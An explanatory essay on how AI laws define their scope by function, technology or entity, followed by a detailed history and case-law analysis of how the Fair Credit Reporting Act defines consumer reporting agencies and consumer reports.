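# Defining Who AI Rules Cover: By Use or by Technology

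## What it means to define who a rule covers

A scope definition is the part of a law or regulation that sets out which companies, products or activities it covers. Banking law, for example, applies to companies that take deposits. The boundary of what a rule covers is its perimeter, and the fact that brings a company or product inside, such as taking deposits, is the trigger. A company outside the perimeter has none of the duties the rule imposes, even if it does much the same thing as a company inside.

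The term "artificial intelligence" is hard to use in defining a rule's scope because it has no settled meaning. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) compared definitions by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments and concluded that lawmakers should not base a rule's scope on the term. Most of the definitions include game-playing programs that don't need regulation. Some exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians, because a machine that fails at its goal does not count as intelligent, even though regulators should worry about exactly that kind of car. Schuett recommends defining scope by the technical methods, applications or capabilities that cause a particular risk.

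Lawmakers are now making these choices. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), three US states have enacted safety laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), Congress is considering several bills, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal statute. ARI also reports that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified, so developers cannot look up whether their next model needs permission.

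### Three kinds of trigger

A function-based definition depends on what a product does or what people use it for, whatever technology it runs on. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, came close to this approach. It would have put duties on companies that build, distribute or use AI systems for decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to things like jobs, banking, insurance or health care. Many AI bills call these consequential decisions.

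A technology-based definition determines which products a rule covers by a technical property. In AI law that property is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Caputo (2025) explains that training compute is an appealing measure because bigger training runs produced more capable models in a roughly predictable way, and regulators could see which companies were assembling the resources for them. Caputo also argues that the link between compute and capability is weakening.

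An entity-based definition depends on facts about the company, such as its revenue or research spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Its model is American financial law, which bases many of an institution's duties on characteristics such as its size, whereas drug law attaches duties to each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain this difference by how the risks arise. A manufacturer's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous after it ships, while a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks.

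Different definitions can give opposite results for the same company. Suppose a firm with forty employees sells employers a score from 0 to 100 for each job applicant, which it produces by feeding the résumé to a language model licensed from a large developer. A function-based definition covers the firm because employers use the score to decide whom to interview. If that definition doesn't mention AI, the firm remains covered as long as it scores applicants, even if it replaces the language model with a spreadsheet. A compute threshold misses the firm, which trained nothing, and covers the model's developer, which may know nothing about the applicants. The $1 billion spending test also misses the firm unless a company that spends that much buys it, in which case the rule covers the firm's work even though its code hasn't changed.

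A rule's trigger does not determine the duties it imposes. A statute could use a compute threshold to select developers, then regulate practices that have little to do with any one model, such as how they guard trade secrets or vet new employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid like this. Lawmakers can also combine triggers. After critics objected that falling prices would bring a growing number of ordinary models over SB 1047's compute threshold, its drafters also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

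### Questions for judging a definition

Schuett draws up a list of requirements for legal definitions from European and American law, and much of it concerns how well a definition fits the rule's purpose. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for that purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Some misfit is normal, since a trigger usually stands in for a harm that has not happened yet, but the amount matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that HB 1709 counted as a decision anything with a material effect on access to a job, and social media algorithms determine who sees a job advertisement. A business that posted a vacancy online might therefore have needed a risk management plan and an impact assessment for its use of social media. This is a critic's reading, and courts might have rejected it, but a small business would have had to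 count on that.

A company also needs to be able to tell in advance whether the rule covers it. European law treats this as a matter of legal certainty. In American law, a statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning can violate due process, a standard that Schuett traces to a 1926 Supreme Court decision. Numerical triggers often make coverage clear, but only if it is also clear what they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger is exact, but it counts spending on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning at or above the level of typical human cognition, and competent lawyers could disagree about which projects have that aim.

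Schuett says people should be able to apply a definition with the information they ordinarily have, but different parties may hold the facts that decide whether a rule applies. In the case of the applicant-scoring firm, the employer knows whether a score of 41 ended somebody's chances, the firm knows what it advertised the score for, and the developer of the licensed model knows how much compute went into training it. An outside agency can probably check a company's revenue more easily than any of these. A company may also prefer not to discover the facts that would bring it under a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law covered only models with a proven dangerous ability, developers would have a reason to stop looking for such abilities, at a time when the public depends on developers to discover them.

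Schuett's list omits how hard it is to escape a definition, which matters a great deal in practice. Evasion means arranging a product, contract or company so that it falls outside a definition while doing much the same thing. The scoring firm could add a sentence to its contracts forbidding customers to use the score for hiring. This is easy to do, but it works only if the law goes by the contract and not by what customers do. A developer near a compute threshold could train a smaller model, which may be less capable, or find a favorable way of counting. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the second wherever the counting rules leave room. Escaping a definition can also be harmless, as when a firm avoids a hiring law by no longer scoring applicants, which is what lawmakers would have wanted.

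Finally, definitions can become outdated. Schuett wants them to contain only elements that are unlikely to change, which is hard to achieve for AI. Perimeter drift occurs when the set of covered companies changes while the text stays the same, because courts reinterpret a word, companies invent a new business model, or the technology changes. A numerical threshold such as 10^26 keeps its meaning while the industry grows past it, whereas courts can broaden or narrow a phrase describing a function with each ruling.

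A legislature can rarely do well on all of these at once, because the closer a trigger is to the harm, the less exact it tends to be. The severity of this tradeoff in practice is hard to judge from AI statutes alone, since most are no more than a few years old. The longest record of it comes from consumer credit.

### Credit reporting before 1970

A credit bureau collects information on how people handle their debts and sells it to lenders. *An Overview and History of Credit Reporting* (Furletti, 2002), which draws on a workshop with executives of the credit bureau TransUnion, describes the American bureaus of the 1950s and 1960s as small and local. Many were cooperatives, in which a town's retailers might pool the names of customers who had fallen behind on their bills and check the pool before extending credit. A bureau usually served one kind of creditor, so banks could not see what finance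 companies or shops had lent. Most bureaus recorded only negative information about debts. Staff also clipped newspaper notices of arrests, promotions, marriages and deaths and attached them to the person's paper file.

Larger firms worked alongside them, investigating people's private lives. The largest was Retail Credit Company, founded in 1899 and now called Equifax, which sold reports to insurers and employers. EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide by a privacy advocacy group, describes investigators who questioned neighbors and filed what they heard about drinking, sexual orientation and unmarried couples living together. Some investigators made up damaging entries. A July 1971 newspaper article, *U.S. moves to curb prying*, distinguished "hard data" on income and payments, where errors were mostly clerical, from "soft data", which was closer to gossip and much harder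 to correct.

Consumers owed less than $6 billion in 1945 and more than $116 billion by 1969, and credit bureaus came to hold files on over 110 million people, according to Senate figures reproduced in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the *Duke Law Journal*. In the early 1950s, *Life* magazine admiringly ranked the bureaus' ability to gather intelligence with that of the FBI and the KGB, as Financial History (2017) recounts. Lauer's *Database Panic* dates the change in mood to 1966, when a congressional committee examined a plan for a shared federal database. The plan died, but the hearings revealed that private credit bureaus already had the public under surveillance.

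More hearings followed. A House subcommittee on invasion of privacy took up commercial credit bureaus in 1968, and the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Fair Credit Reporting* (1969) records five days of hearings in May 1969. That March, CBS News had set up a fake company with a rented mailbox and written to twenty credit bureaus, asking for reports on people whose names it had picked at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus mailed the reports. The broadcast cut between this test and the head of the bureaus' trade association, who was saying that only legitimate lenders could get reports.

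Most of the problems the Senate committee listed were about people's helplessness. Someone refused a loan often had no way to learn that a report was the cause, see the file, or get a mistake corrected. Files recorded lawsuits over unpaid bills but left out how they ended. The courts gave little help, because nearly every state that had considered the matter required a person suing a bureau for defamation to prove malice.

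Representative Leonor Sullivan and Senator William Proxmire led the effort behind the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Senate added its bill to a measure about secret foreign bank accounts shortly before Congress adjourned in 1970, and the act took effect on April 25, 1971. It requires a "consumer reporting agency" to keep its reports accurate, supply them only for certain purposes and tell people what is in their files. EPIC calls it the first federal law to regulate private businesses' use of personal information.

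The Act names no companies. The Senate text in the Congressional Record (1969) covered "any person" who regularly assembled and evaluated information on consumers to provide reports to others, whether for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". The last phrase fits the town retailers who shared a list of bad debtors. In the final law, "assembling and evaluating" became "assembling or evaluating", so either activity was enough.

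The sponsors' reasons for describing an activity instead of listing firms have to be inferred, but the state of the industry makes the choice easy to understand. There were hundreds of bureaus, many of them tiny, and no federal agency kept track of them. In March 1970, Cardon sent the Federal Reserve Board a draft reply to Congress (*Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 1970), in which the Board said it had "virtually no contact" with the companies. The Board also declined to write detailed regulations, and the Senate had already dropped that task from its bill, so the statute itself had to identify the companies it covered. A list would also have gone out of date, because computers made small bureaus uneconomic, and by the end of the 1970s a handful of companies had bought or allied with many of the local ones.

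### What credit reporting can and cannot teach about AI

The Act defines who it covers by what they do, and people have been arguing about that definition for more than fifty years. In 1971 federal agencies were already suggesting different answers to how often a company had to issue reports to be covered. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposal to bring more data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, under the same definition. In between, the industry moved from newspaper clippings to national databases, and its customers came to include phone companies, hospitals and utilities. Few other laws show so fully what happens to a definition based on an activity when the technology used for that activity is replaced. Some AI products do similar work. The invented scoring firm, for example, sells employers a judgment about a named person.

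Some critics think the Act did harm, despite its long life. Looking back after forty years, the Cato Institute argued that regulation had kept the credit reporting business from changing, which benefited the companies already in it, and that Congress had cut off remedies that courts might have developed.

The comparison is weaker for some AI rules than for others. The Act covers information about individuals, and Congress deliberately excluded reports on businesses. A rule for frontier models may cover a system that holds no files on anyone, so the Act's history offers little direct evidence about compute thresholds.

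Harm under the Act also falls on one person at a time. An applicant who loses a job or a loan learns that a report was involved and can dispute it. SB 1047 was about "critical harms", meaning events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A regulator who waited for complaints about such events would act too late, which is a reason to accept a cruder trigger that applies earlier.

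The two laws also differ in enforcement. The Act lets people sue for their losses and lawyers' fees when an agency is negligent, and for punitive damages when it willfully breaks the law. Private plaintiffs have therefore repeatedly asked judges to decide who is a consumer reporting agency, in cases no government office would have pursued. SB 1047 would have relied on the state attorney general to seek damages. Under such a law, a vague definition could go years without a court ruling, and in the meantime each company's lawyers would decide whether the law covered it.

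## How the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer reporting agency

Two linked definitions in section 1681a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code set the scope of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Paragraph (f) defines a "consumer reporting agency", the kind of company the Act regulates, and paragraph (d) defines a "consumer report", the product such a company sells. Congress has amended the section six times since 1970 without changing paragraph (f), so a description written for firms with paper files still determines which database companies the Act covers.

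### Who counts as an agency

Paragraph (f) applies to "any person", which includes individuals, partnerships, corporations, cooperatives and government bodies, so a private investigator who works alone can be a consumer reporting agency.

The person must work "for monetary fees, dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis". This excludes anyone who shares information as a favor, such as a former boss who takes a reference call.

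The person must also do the work "regularly", for which the Act sets no numerical threshold. But the person need only do it "in whole or in part", so reporting can be a sideline. A payroll processor that also sells employment histories to lenders could be an agency even if nearly all its revenue comes from processing paychecks.

A consumer reporting agency must be "assembling or evaluating" information. A bureau assembles information when it gathers records and passes them on without comment, and a company evaluates information when it turns someone else's records into a score. The firm that scores résumés for employers could therefore meet this condition without keeping files on anyone.

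Whether a company meets this condition depends on who does the work, even when the customer gets much the same document. Lenders often want reports from two or three bureaus merged into one. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the Act from the start. Its staff summary, *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), describes a 1997 opinion in which the staff treated a company that sold merged reports as an agency, but not a company that sold software lenders could use to merge the reports themselves.

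The information can be credit information or any "other information on consumers", and the Act defines a consumer as an individual. This part of the definition does not limit the subject matter, so the Act reaches well beyond lending. The FTC's overview, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, gives credit bureaus, medical information companies and tenant screening services as examples of consumer reporting agencies.

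The company must do all this "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The words "third parties" exclude a bank that builds files on borrowers for its own lending decisions. The purpose requirement is harder to apply, because inspecting a company's product doesn't reveal its purpose. Two firms can hold identical files, and only the one that assembled them to supply consumer reports is an agency. Paragraph (f) also requires some use of interstate commerce, but using the telephone or the mail is enough.

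### What counts as a report

A consumer report can be written or oral, so a phone call can qualify. It must come from a consumer reporting agency and bear on at least one of seven characteristics of a person. Three concern money: credit worthiness, credit standing and credit capacity. The other four are character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living, which investigators used to ask a person's neighbors about.

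Very little information about a person falls outside all seven categories. FTC staff include evictions, driving records, education and professional licenses, but not a telephone directory, which gives only names, addresses and numbers. A list of names and addresses does become a series of consumer reports if the seller picked the names by a credit criterion, such as having an active credit account updated in the past six months. The information must also concern an identifiable person, so a warning that an online purchase looks fraudulent is not a consumer report if it is based only on the time of day, the place and the amount.

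The seven characteristics exclude little, so whether a report is covered depends mostly on the rest of the definition. The information must be for "serving as a factor in establishing the consumer's eligibility" for something. A factor need not be decisive, so a report counts even if it was only one of several things considered. Paragraph (d) directly names two kinds of eligibility. The first is for credit or insurance that is mainly for personal, family or household use. The second is for "employment purposes", which include promotion, reassignment and keeping a job as well as getting one.

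It then adds any other purpose for which the Act allows an agency to supply a report. The U.S. Code lists these under *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, and they include government licenses that depend on an applicant's finances, child support, and a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer initiated. The last covers reports to landlords, because applying for an apartment initiates a transaction.

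Paragraph (d) covers information that is "used or expected to be used or collected" for an eligibility decision, and any one of the three is enough. Whether information was used this way depends on what the buyer did after the sale, and whether it was expected to be used this way depends on what the seller anticipated. Whether it was collected for eligibility decisions depends on why the seller gathered it, perhaps years earlier and with other customers in mind.

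The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Yang v. Government Employees Insurance Company* (1998) that any one of the three is enough. The insurer had bought a report from Equifax to check whether a man's accident claim was honest, which is not one of the Act's purposes. The report was still a consumer report because Equifax had compiled the information for credit decisions and expected customers to use it for them.

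### The circle and the way out of it

The two definitions refer to each other. Information is a consumer report only if it comes from a consumer reporting agency, and a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it sets out to furnish consumer reports.

The statute's definitions are circular, because an agency must furnish consumer reports and a consumer report must come from an agency. A new company that sells tenants' rental histories to landlords could therefore be classified as an agency or not, and either answer would be consistent with the words of the statute. The company would naturally prefer not to be an agency, since its histories would then not be consumer reports, however landlords used them.

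The definitions stop being circular if "consumer reports" in paragraph (f) is read as describing a kind of information, leaving aside for the moment the requirement that an agency supply it. Whether a company is an agency then depends on a factual question, which is whether it regularly gathers or evaluates information, for pay, in order to supply others with material that bears on one of the seven characteristics and serves eligibility decisions. The rental history company advertises and sells its histories to landlords, who use them to choose tenants, so it is an agency and its histories are consumer reports. FTC staff describe "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" as "mutually dependent" terms and say they must be read together.

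The requirement that the information come from an agency still matters because it excludes sources that provide information only occasionally. For example, a former employer's opinion of a job applicant is not a consumer report, even if the new employer bases its decision on it.

The list of permissible purposes creates a second circularity, because it both helps to define a consumer report and limits what buyers may do with one. If only the buyer's actual use counted, a man who bought his neighbor's credit file out of curiosity would have no permissible purpose, but the file would not be a consumer report, so the limits would not apply to it. Another appeals court had noticed this problem in 1988, and the Eleventh Circuit quoted its conclusion that the limits would be "essentially rendered meaningless". The words "expected" and "collected" prevent that result, because a file that a bureau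 collected for lenders remains a consumer report no matter who buys it.

### What Congress left out

Paragraph (d) also excludes some communications that would otherwise qualify as consumer reports. The most important exclusion dates from 1970 and covers information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever is making the report. It lets a bank tell a bureau that a customer missed three payments, or a landlord describe a tenant's record, without becoming a consumer reporting agency. The system depends on this exclusion because bureaus get most of their information from businesses that report regularly on their own customers. Since 1996 those businesses have had separate duties to report accurately.

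Because of the word "solely," the exclusion does not cover a bank's report that includes both its own experience with a customer and something it learned from the customer's employer.

The other large exclusion dates from 1996 and covers affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership or control. A bank may freely give its affiliates information about its own dealings with a customer. It may also share other information, such as the income stated on a loan application or a report from a credit bureau, if it clearly discloses this and gives the customer a chance to refuse beforehand. A financial group can therefore pool what its bank, insurer and mortgage lender know about a person. If three unrelated companies set up the same exchange, the one supplying the information could become a consumer reporting agency. The definition is based on function, but this exclusion depends on ownership,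 so a group can qualify for it by buying a company instead of contracting with it.

Congress narrowed this exclusion in 2003 by removing medical information from it and making affiliate sharing subject to a new section on marketing. A company that turns someone down because of information from an affiliate must also tell the person so. If the person then asks in writing, the company must describe the nature of the information within 30 days.

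The remaining exclusions are narrower. Under one, a card issuer's approval of a purchase does not count as a consumer report. Another lets a finance company tell a car dealer whether it will lend to the dealer's customer, as long as the customer learns who made the decision. Recruiters may interview a candidate's former colleagues and pass on what they hear, but only if the candidate agreed beforehand and can find out what is in the file. Since 2003, outside investigators have been able to report to an employer on suspected misconduct at work. If the employer then punishes a worker, it must give the worker a summary of the findings.

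### What follows from being covered

An agency may supply a report only for a purpose on the Act's list. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* require it to make buyers identify themselves, state their purposes and certify that they will use the information for nothing else. It must make a reasonable effort to verify what a new buyer tells it, and it must refuse to sell if it has reasonable grounds to think the buyer will use the report for a purpose not on the list.

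The agency must also follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", which requires care but does not guarantee that every entry is right. Under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, an agency that reports arrests, lawsuits and similar records to employers has an additional duty. It must either tell the person at the time that it is reporting the information and who is receiving it, or keep "strict procedures" to make sure the records are complete and up to date.

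People have a right to see their files and to learn where most of the information came from and who has bought reports on them. The right does not cover "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors", an exception that matters more as companies sell predictions instead of records.

Anyone who finds a mistake can dispute it for free. According to the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency then has 30 days to investigate, plus up to 15 more if the person sends further information during that time. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute on to whoever supplied the item. The burden is on the agency, which must correct or delete any item that turns out to be wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.

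Buyers of reports also have duties. A lender, insurer or employer that takes an adverse action because of a report, such as refusing a loan or charging more for a policy, must notify the person. The notice must name the agency and mention the rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute it. Employers must also get the applicant's written permission before ordering a report and, in most cases, give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

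People need the notice to use their other rights, because they cannot dispute a file they don't know exists. A company outside the definition mostly avoids this exposure. If a lender refuses credit because of information from a source that is not an agency, the U.S. Code requires the lender only to tell the person that they can ask for the reasons. If the person asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must disclose the nature of the information but does not have to name the source. An employer that rejects an applicant because of information from an unrelated company outside the Act owes no notice under this provision.

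Lawsuits are the largest cost of being covered. For willful violations, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* lets a person collect between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss. Congress added this fixed sum in 1996. The sums add up when a company treats everyone alike. If a willful violation affected 50,000 people, the fixed sums alone would total between $5 million and $50 million. The Supreme Court has since made it harder for people without a concrete injury to sue in federal court, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

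Lawsuits over store receipts suggest how strongly the fixed sum encourages people to sue. A 2003 amendment barred merchants from printing a card's expiration date, or more than the last five digits of its number, on a customer's receipt. Many merchants shortened the number but left the date, and almost immediately they faced hundreds of lawsuits alleging willful violations. Congress later found that none of the suits claimed harm to anyone's identity, and in 2008 it excused the merchants retroactively.

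The Act also shields companies from some claims under state law, as the National Consumer Law Center article *Data Gatherers Evading the FCRA May Find Themselves Still in Hot Water* points out. A company that persuades a court that the Act doesn't apply to it loses that protection. Whether avoiding the Act is worthwhile depends on how strong the state's law is, and a nationwide company has to consider the laws of all fifty states.

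### One file, three buyers

Suppose a data company keeps a file on a woman called Dana Ortiz. The file contains her past addresses, her estimated income, two late payments on a store card, an eviction lawsuit from 2022 and a list of her purchases. The company gathered this information from shops and court records, and it sells files like hers every day.

A lender buys the file to decide whether to give Ortiz a loan for a family car. The file bears on her credit standing, the lender uses it to decide her eligibility, and the company gathered it partly to sell to lenders. The file is therefore a consumer report, and the company is a consumer reporting agency. The lender must certify its purpose before the sale. If the lender refuses the loan because of the file, it must notify Ortiz and name the company.

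Ortiz asks for her file and sees that the eviction lawsuit was against the previous tenant at her address. She disputes the record, and the company must delete it if it can't be verified. If the company had never taken reasonable steps to match court records to the right people, she could sue for her losses. If a court found that the failure was willful, she could claim the fixed sum instead.

If a furniture retailer buys the same file to decide whether to send Ortiz a catalog, nobody is deciding her eligibility for anything, so whether the Act applies depends on the seller. If the seller sells only to advertisers, gathered the information for advertising and expects no other use, none of the three tests is met and the Act does not apply. Ortiz then has no right under it to see the file or have the eviction lawsuit removed from it.

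If the company also sells to lenders, the file is already a consumer report because of why the company collected it. Sending catalogs is not a permissible purpose, so the company may not sell the file to the retailer and the retailer may not buy it. The Act makes an exception for firm offers of credit or insurance, which the sender will honor if the person meets its criteria. The retailer could therefore get Ortiz's name, address, and limited other information to offer her a store card, unless she has opted out of such offers.

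The advertising company could still count as a consumer reporting agency if the retailer secretly used its file to refuse Ortiz a store card, because the file would then have been "used" for an eligibility decision. But the company is an agency only if its purpose was to supply such reports, and one customer's breach of contract is weak evidence of that. FTC staff would excuse a seller that could not reasonably have anticipated the use and took steps to prevent it, such as requiring certifications, auditing customers and acting against those who broke the rules. A seller that knows its customers do this and keeps supplying them has a much weaker defense, and the courts have had to decide when knowledge amounts to purpose.

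The third buyer is a journalist writing about evictions. If the company had sold only to newsrooms and researchers, the Act would not apply. Because it also sells to lenders, the file is a consumer report, and journalism is not one of the purposes for which the Act permits a sale. The company may not sell the file to the journalist without Ortiz's written instructions, even though anyone can read about the eviction lawsuit at the courthouse.

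This answer depends on the word "collected", which the FTC staff's short statement of the definition leaves out. If only "used or expected to be used" counted, the company could argue that a file sold openly to a journalist was not a consumer report. Elsewhere in the same document, however, the staff rely on the stricter result when they argue that state motor vehicle departments should not count as agencies, partly because reporters could no longer get public records from them if they did.

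A journalist who got around the rule by posing as a lender would be personally liable, because anyone who obtains a report under false pretenses owes the person it concerns actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater. That liability would make it risky to repeat CBS News's 1969 test of credit bureaus today.

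## How courts decide which companies are consumer reporting agencies

Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a company depends on the company's purpose, a word the Act doesn't define. A seller and its customer can have different purposes for the same file, and either may misstate theirs. Federal appeals courts have had to decide whose purpose counts and what proves it.

Courts' decisions depend partly on what else the seller does. Equifax is a consumer reporting agency because it sells credit reports, so a dispute over another Equifax product is only about whether that product is also a consumer report. A company that denies being an agency can win by showing that its own purpose was not to provide consumer reports, regardless of how its customers used the information.

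### The seller's purpose and the buyer's

In 1983, a Texas company called WNS had about fifty franchised picture-frame shops named Deck The Walls. Three sisters in Illinois ran a small business with the same name from one of their homes, and offered to give up their claim to the name for $100,000. WNS's lawyers ordered Equifax reports on the sisters and their husbands. The reports covered their credit histories and reputations, and included information from interviews with neighbors.

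A jury found that WNS had violated the Act and awarded the couples $700 for their losses and $27,000 in punitive damages. The Seventh Circuit overturned the verdict in *Ippolito v. WNS, Inc.* (1988) after examining the words "used", "expected to be used" and "collected". WNS had used the reports to investigate an opponent in a legal dispute, which both sides agreed was not a consumer purpose. Equifax expected WNS to use them, like earlier reports, to screen people who wanted to open a franchise, which was a business purpose.

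The remaining question was why Equifax had collected the information. It searched its files in the same way when it prepared reports on job applicants, so it may well have gathered some of the material for employers, which would make the reports WNS bought consumer reports. But a buyer is liable only if it knew or should have known that it was getting a consumer report, and the judges called Equifax's reason for collecting the data "peculiarly within Equifax's knowledge". An Equifax salesman had told WNS that the Act applied to a different product, for screening employees, and hadn't mentioned the Act when discussing this one. The distinction Equifax drew between its products therefore protected WNS from liability.

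Judge Reynolds agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule. He thought the type of transaction should determine whether the Act applies, regardless of the seller's expectations, so the Act would not cover people involved in a trademark dispute.

The Federal Trade Commission and the credit bureau Trans Union had a longer dispute over the word "collected". Trans Union sold marketers lists of names and addresses from its credit files, with titles such as "Empty Nesters" and "Suburban Elite". Buyers knew that everyone on the lists had at least two credit accounts, which the industry calls tradelines. The FTC reasoned that credit reports show a person's tradelines, so Trans Union must have collected that information for credit decisions. It concluded that the lists were consumer reports and that Trans Union couldn't sell them for marketing.

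In the D.C. Circuit's *Trans Union Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1996), the judges agreed that marketing is not a permissible purpose but rejected the FTC's inference that the lists were consumer reports because credit reports contain the same information. Credit reports also contain names, so the same logic would make a bare list of names a consumer report, which the FTC did not claim. The FTC had also allowed a competitor, TRW, to sell lists sorted by age and zip code, and the judges thought a Beverly Hills zip code was at least as good a clue to creditworthiness as the fact that someone had once borrowed money. They sent the case back for evidence that Trans Union intended the mere existence of an account to help lenders make credit decisions, or that anyone used it or expected to use it that way.

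The FTC then held a trial that lasted more than a month. Lenders and builders of credit-scoring models testified that they considered credit limits, the dates of loans, and the number and type of accounts. One bank's employee said that applicants needed at least one tradeline to qualify for a card. Trans Union answered that banks look for a tradeline only to see whether a file contains enough information to judge. In *Trans Union Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit conceded that Trans Union might be right but found enough evidence to uphold the FTC's order. The FTC describes the result as a ban on selling marketers the names of people who meet specific credit criteria, such as having an auto loan or two or more mortgages.

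The 2001 ruling supports the FTC's reading of the Act less than it appears to. The FTC had treated any information that lenders use in scoring models, or in choosing whom to send guaranteed offers, as a factor in eligibility. Trans Union never properly challenged that interpretation, so the judges did not rule on it. They also called it a "potentially troubling inconsistency" that the FTC still let Trans Union sell names and addresses, which lenders consider too.

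If the FTC's reading is right, data can become covered without any action by the seller. Once lenders start using a new kind of information in their scoring models, an agency that has been selling it to marketers may be selling consumer reports. The seller may have no easy way to foresee this perimeter drift.

Thomson Reuters, by contrast, denied being an agency. Its CLEAR platform gives subscribers summaries of court, vehicle, property and licensing records. Most subscribers are government agencies and police, and they run about 100,000 searches a day. In November 2014 Georgia's Department of Public Health used CLEAR to check Lindsey Kidd, its top candidate for a job in an immunization program. The report falsely showed a theft conviction, and she lost the job.

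In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp.* (2019), the Second Circuit held that "for the purpose of" in the definition of a consumer reporting agency requires specific intent. Thomson Reuters would therefore be an agency only if it wanted its information to serve as consumer reports, and it would not be enough that this was likely to happen. The court rejected Kidd's argument that a company is an agency if it means to sell reports on people and those reports turn out to fit the definition of a consumer report.

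The judges inferred Thomson Reuters' intent from its efforts to prevent uses covered by the Act. It marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks, and reviewed how each applicant planned to use it. Subscribers signed a contract that ruled out covered uses, renewed that promise every two years and confirmed their purpose before each search. The company received reports that 46 of the 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016 were for a purpose the Act covers. It concluded that 12 were not misuse, made the users behind another 24 renew their promise, and closed the accounts responsible for the remaining 10.

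Kidd warned that sellers would escape the Act by adding disclaimers. The judges answered that a disclaimer alone is not enough, and noted that the FTC had already enforced the Act against a company that disclaimed being an agency. If a seller knows that customers are making substantial use of its information as consumer reports and fails to take adequate steps to stop or monitor them, a jury could infer the necessary intent. A disclaimer still helps. When one advertisement suggested using CLEAR to investigate employees, the judges pointed to the disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

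A buyer's use of a report in a lending or hiring decision is enough to make it a consumer report if an established agency sold it. If the seller says it isn't an agency, that use is only evidence of what the seller intended.

### Whether a software supplier assembles or evaluates

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders. Lenders use its Desktop Underwriter program to find out in advance whether Fannie Mae would buy a particular loan. The lender enters the borrower's details and imports a credit report bought from a credit bureau, and the program produces a document called Findings.

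In 2008, Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home for less than they owed and the lender accepted the loss, an arrangement called a short sale. Fannie Mae would not buy a loan if the borrower had a short sale in the past two years or a foreclosure in the past seven. The credit bureaus had no payment code for a short sale, and Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat one ambiguous code as a foreclosure. Three of the eight Findings on the Zabriskies wrongly reported a foreclosure, and two lenders turned them down. A jury awarded them $30,000, and the trial court added about $721,000 in lawyers' fees and costs.

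Fannie Mae appealed, and the Ninth Circuit judges wrote two versions of their opinion in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The first, issued in January, held that lenders assembled and evaluated the information and that Fannie Mae only supplied a tool. The judges wrote that the person who uses a tool performs the act, not the toolmaker, and they cited the FTC staff's exception for software sellers.

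The argument that a company only provides a software tool could have helped many companies besides Fannie Mae. The law firm Orrick's note *District Court cites 9th Circuit, holds Fannie Mae is not a CRA* (2019) describes how a California trial court ruled for Fannie Mae in a similar case that February. The National Consumer Law Center warned that the Ninth Circuit's opinion supported criminal background check and tenant screening firms that claimed to be mere software providers. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2019) and four other groups urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

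The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, but in October the judges replaced their opinion. The amended version drops the tool argument and assumes, without deciding, that Fannie Mae assembles or evaluates information. The judges ruled for Fannie Mae solely on the question of purpose, because it offers the program to tell lenders which loans it will buy and does not intend to supply them with reports on borrowers. They added that Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, and that the duties of a consumer reporting agency would have required it to deal with borrowers.

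Judge Lasnik dissented from both opinions, and his second dissent has the fullest discussion of the software question in the case. Lenders accessed Desktop Underwriter through Fannie Mae's network, the subscription agreement named Fannie Mae as the lender's agent for obtaining credit data, and the bureaus paid Fannie Mae a dollar for each report. In its 1997 letter, by contrast, the FTC staff had assumed that the seller had no further connection to the information. Lasnik concluded that lenders were subscribing to a service and that Fannie Mae was doing the assembling and evaluating.

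Lasnik also disagreed about the purpose of the Findings, which ran to five or six pages and covered the borrower's credit history, scores and income. Fannie Mae could approve a loan's risk in the Findings while stating that it would not buy the loan, which would be pointless if the Findings were meant only to announce what it would buy. Lasnik accepted that Fannie Mae would probably have faced no claim under the Act if it had only answered whether it would buy the loan, but he thought it became a consumer reporting agency when it also reported a foreclosure.

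In 2017, another panel of the court had considered nearly identical facts in *McCalmont v. FNMA* and let borrowers pursue their claim that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. That decision was unpublished and does not bind later panels. Judge Bea dissented, arguing that the Findings described the loan and communicated nothing about the borrowers.

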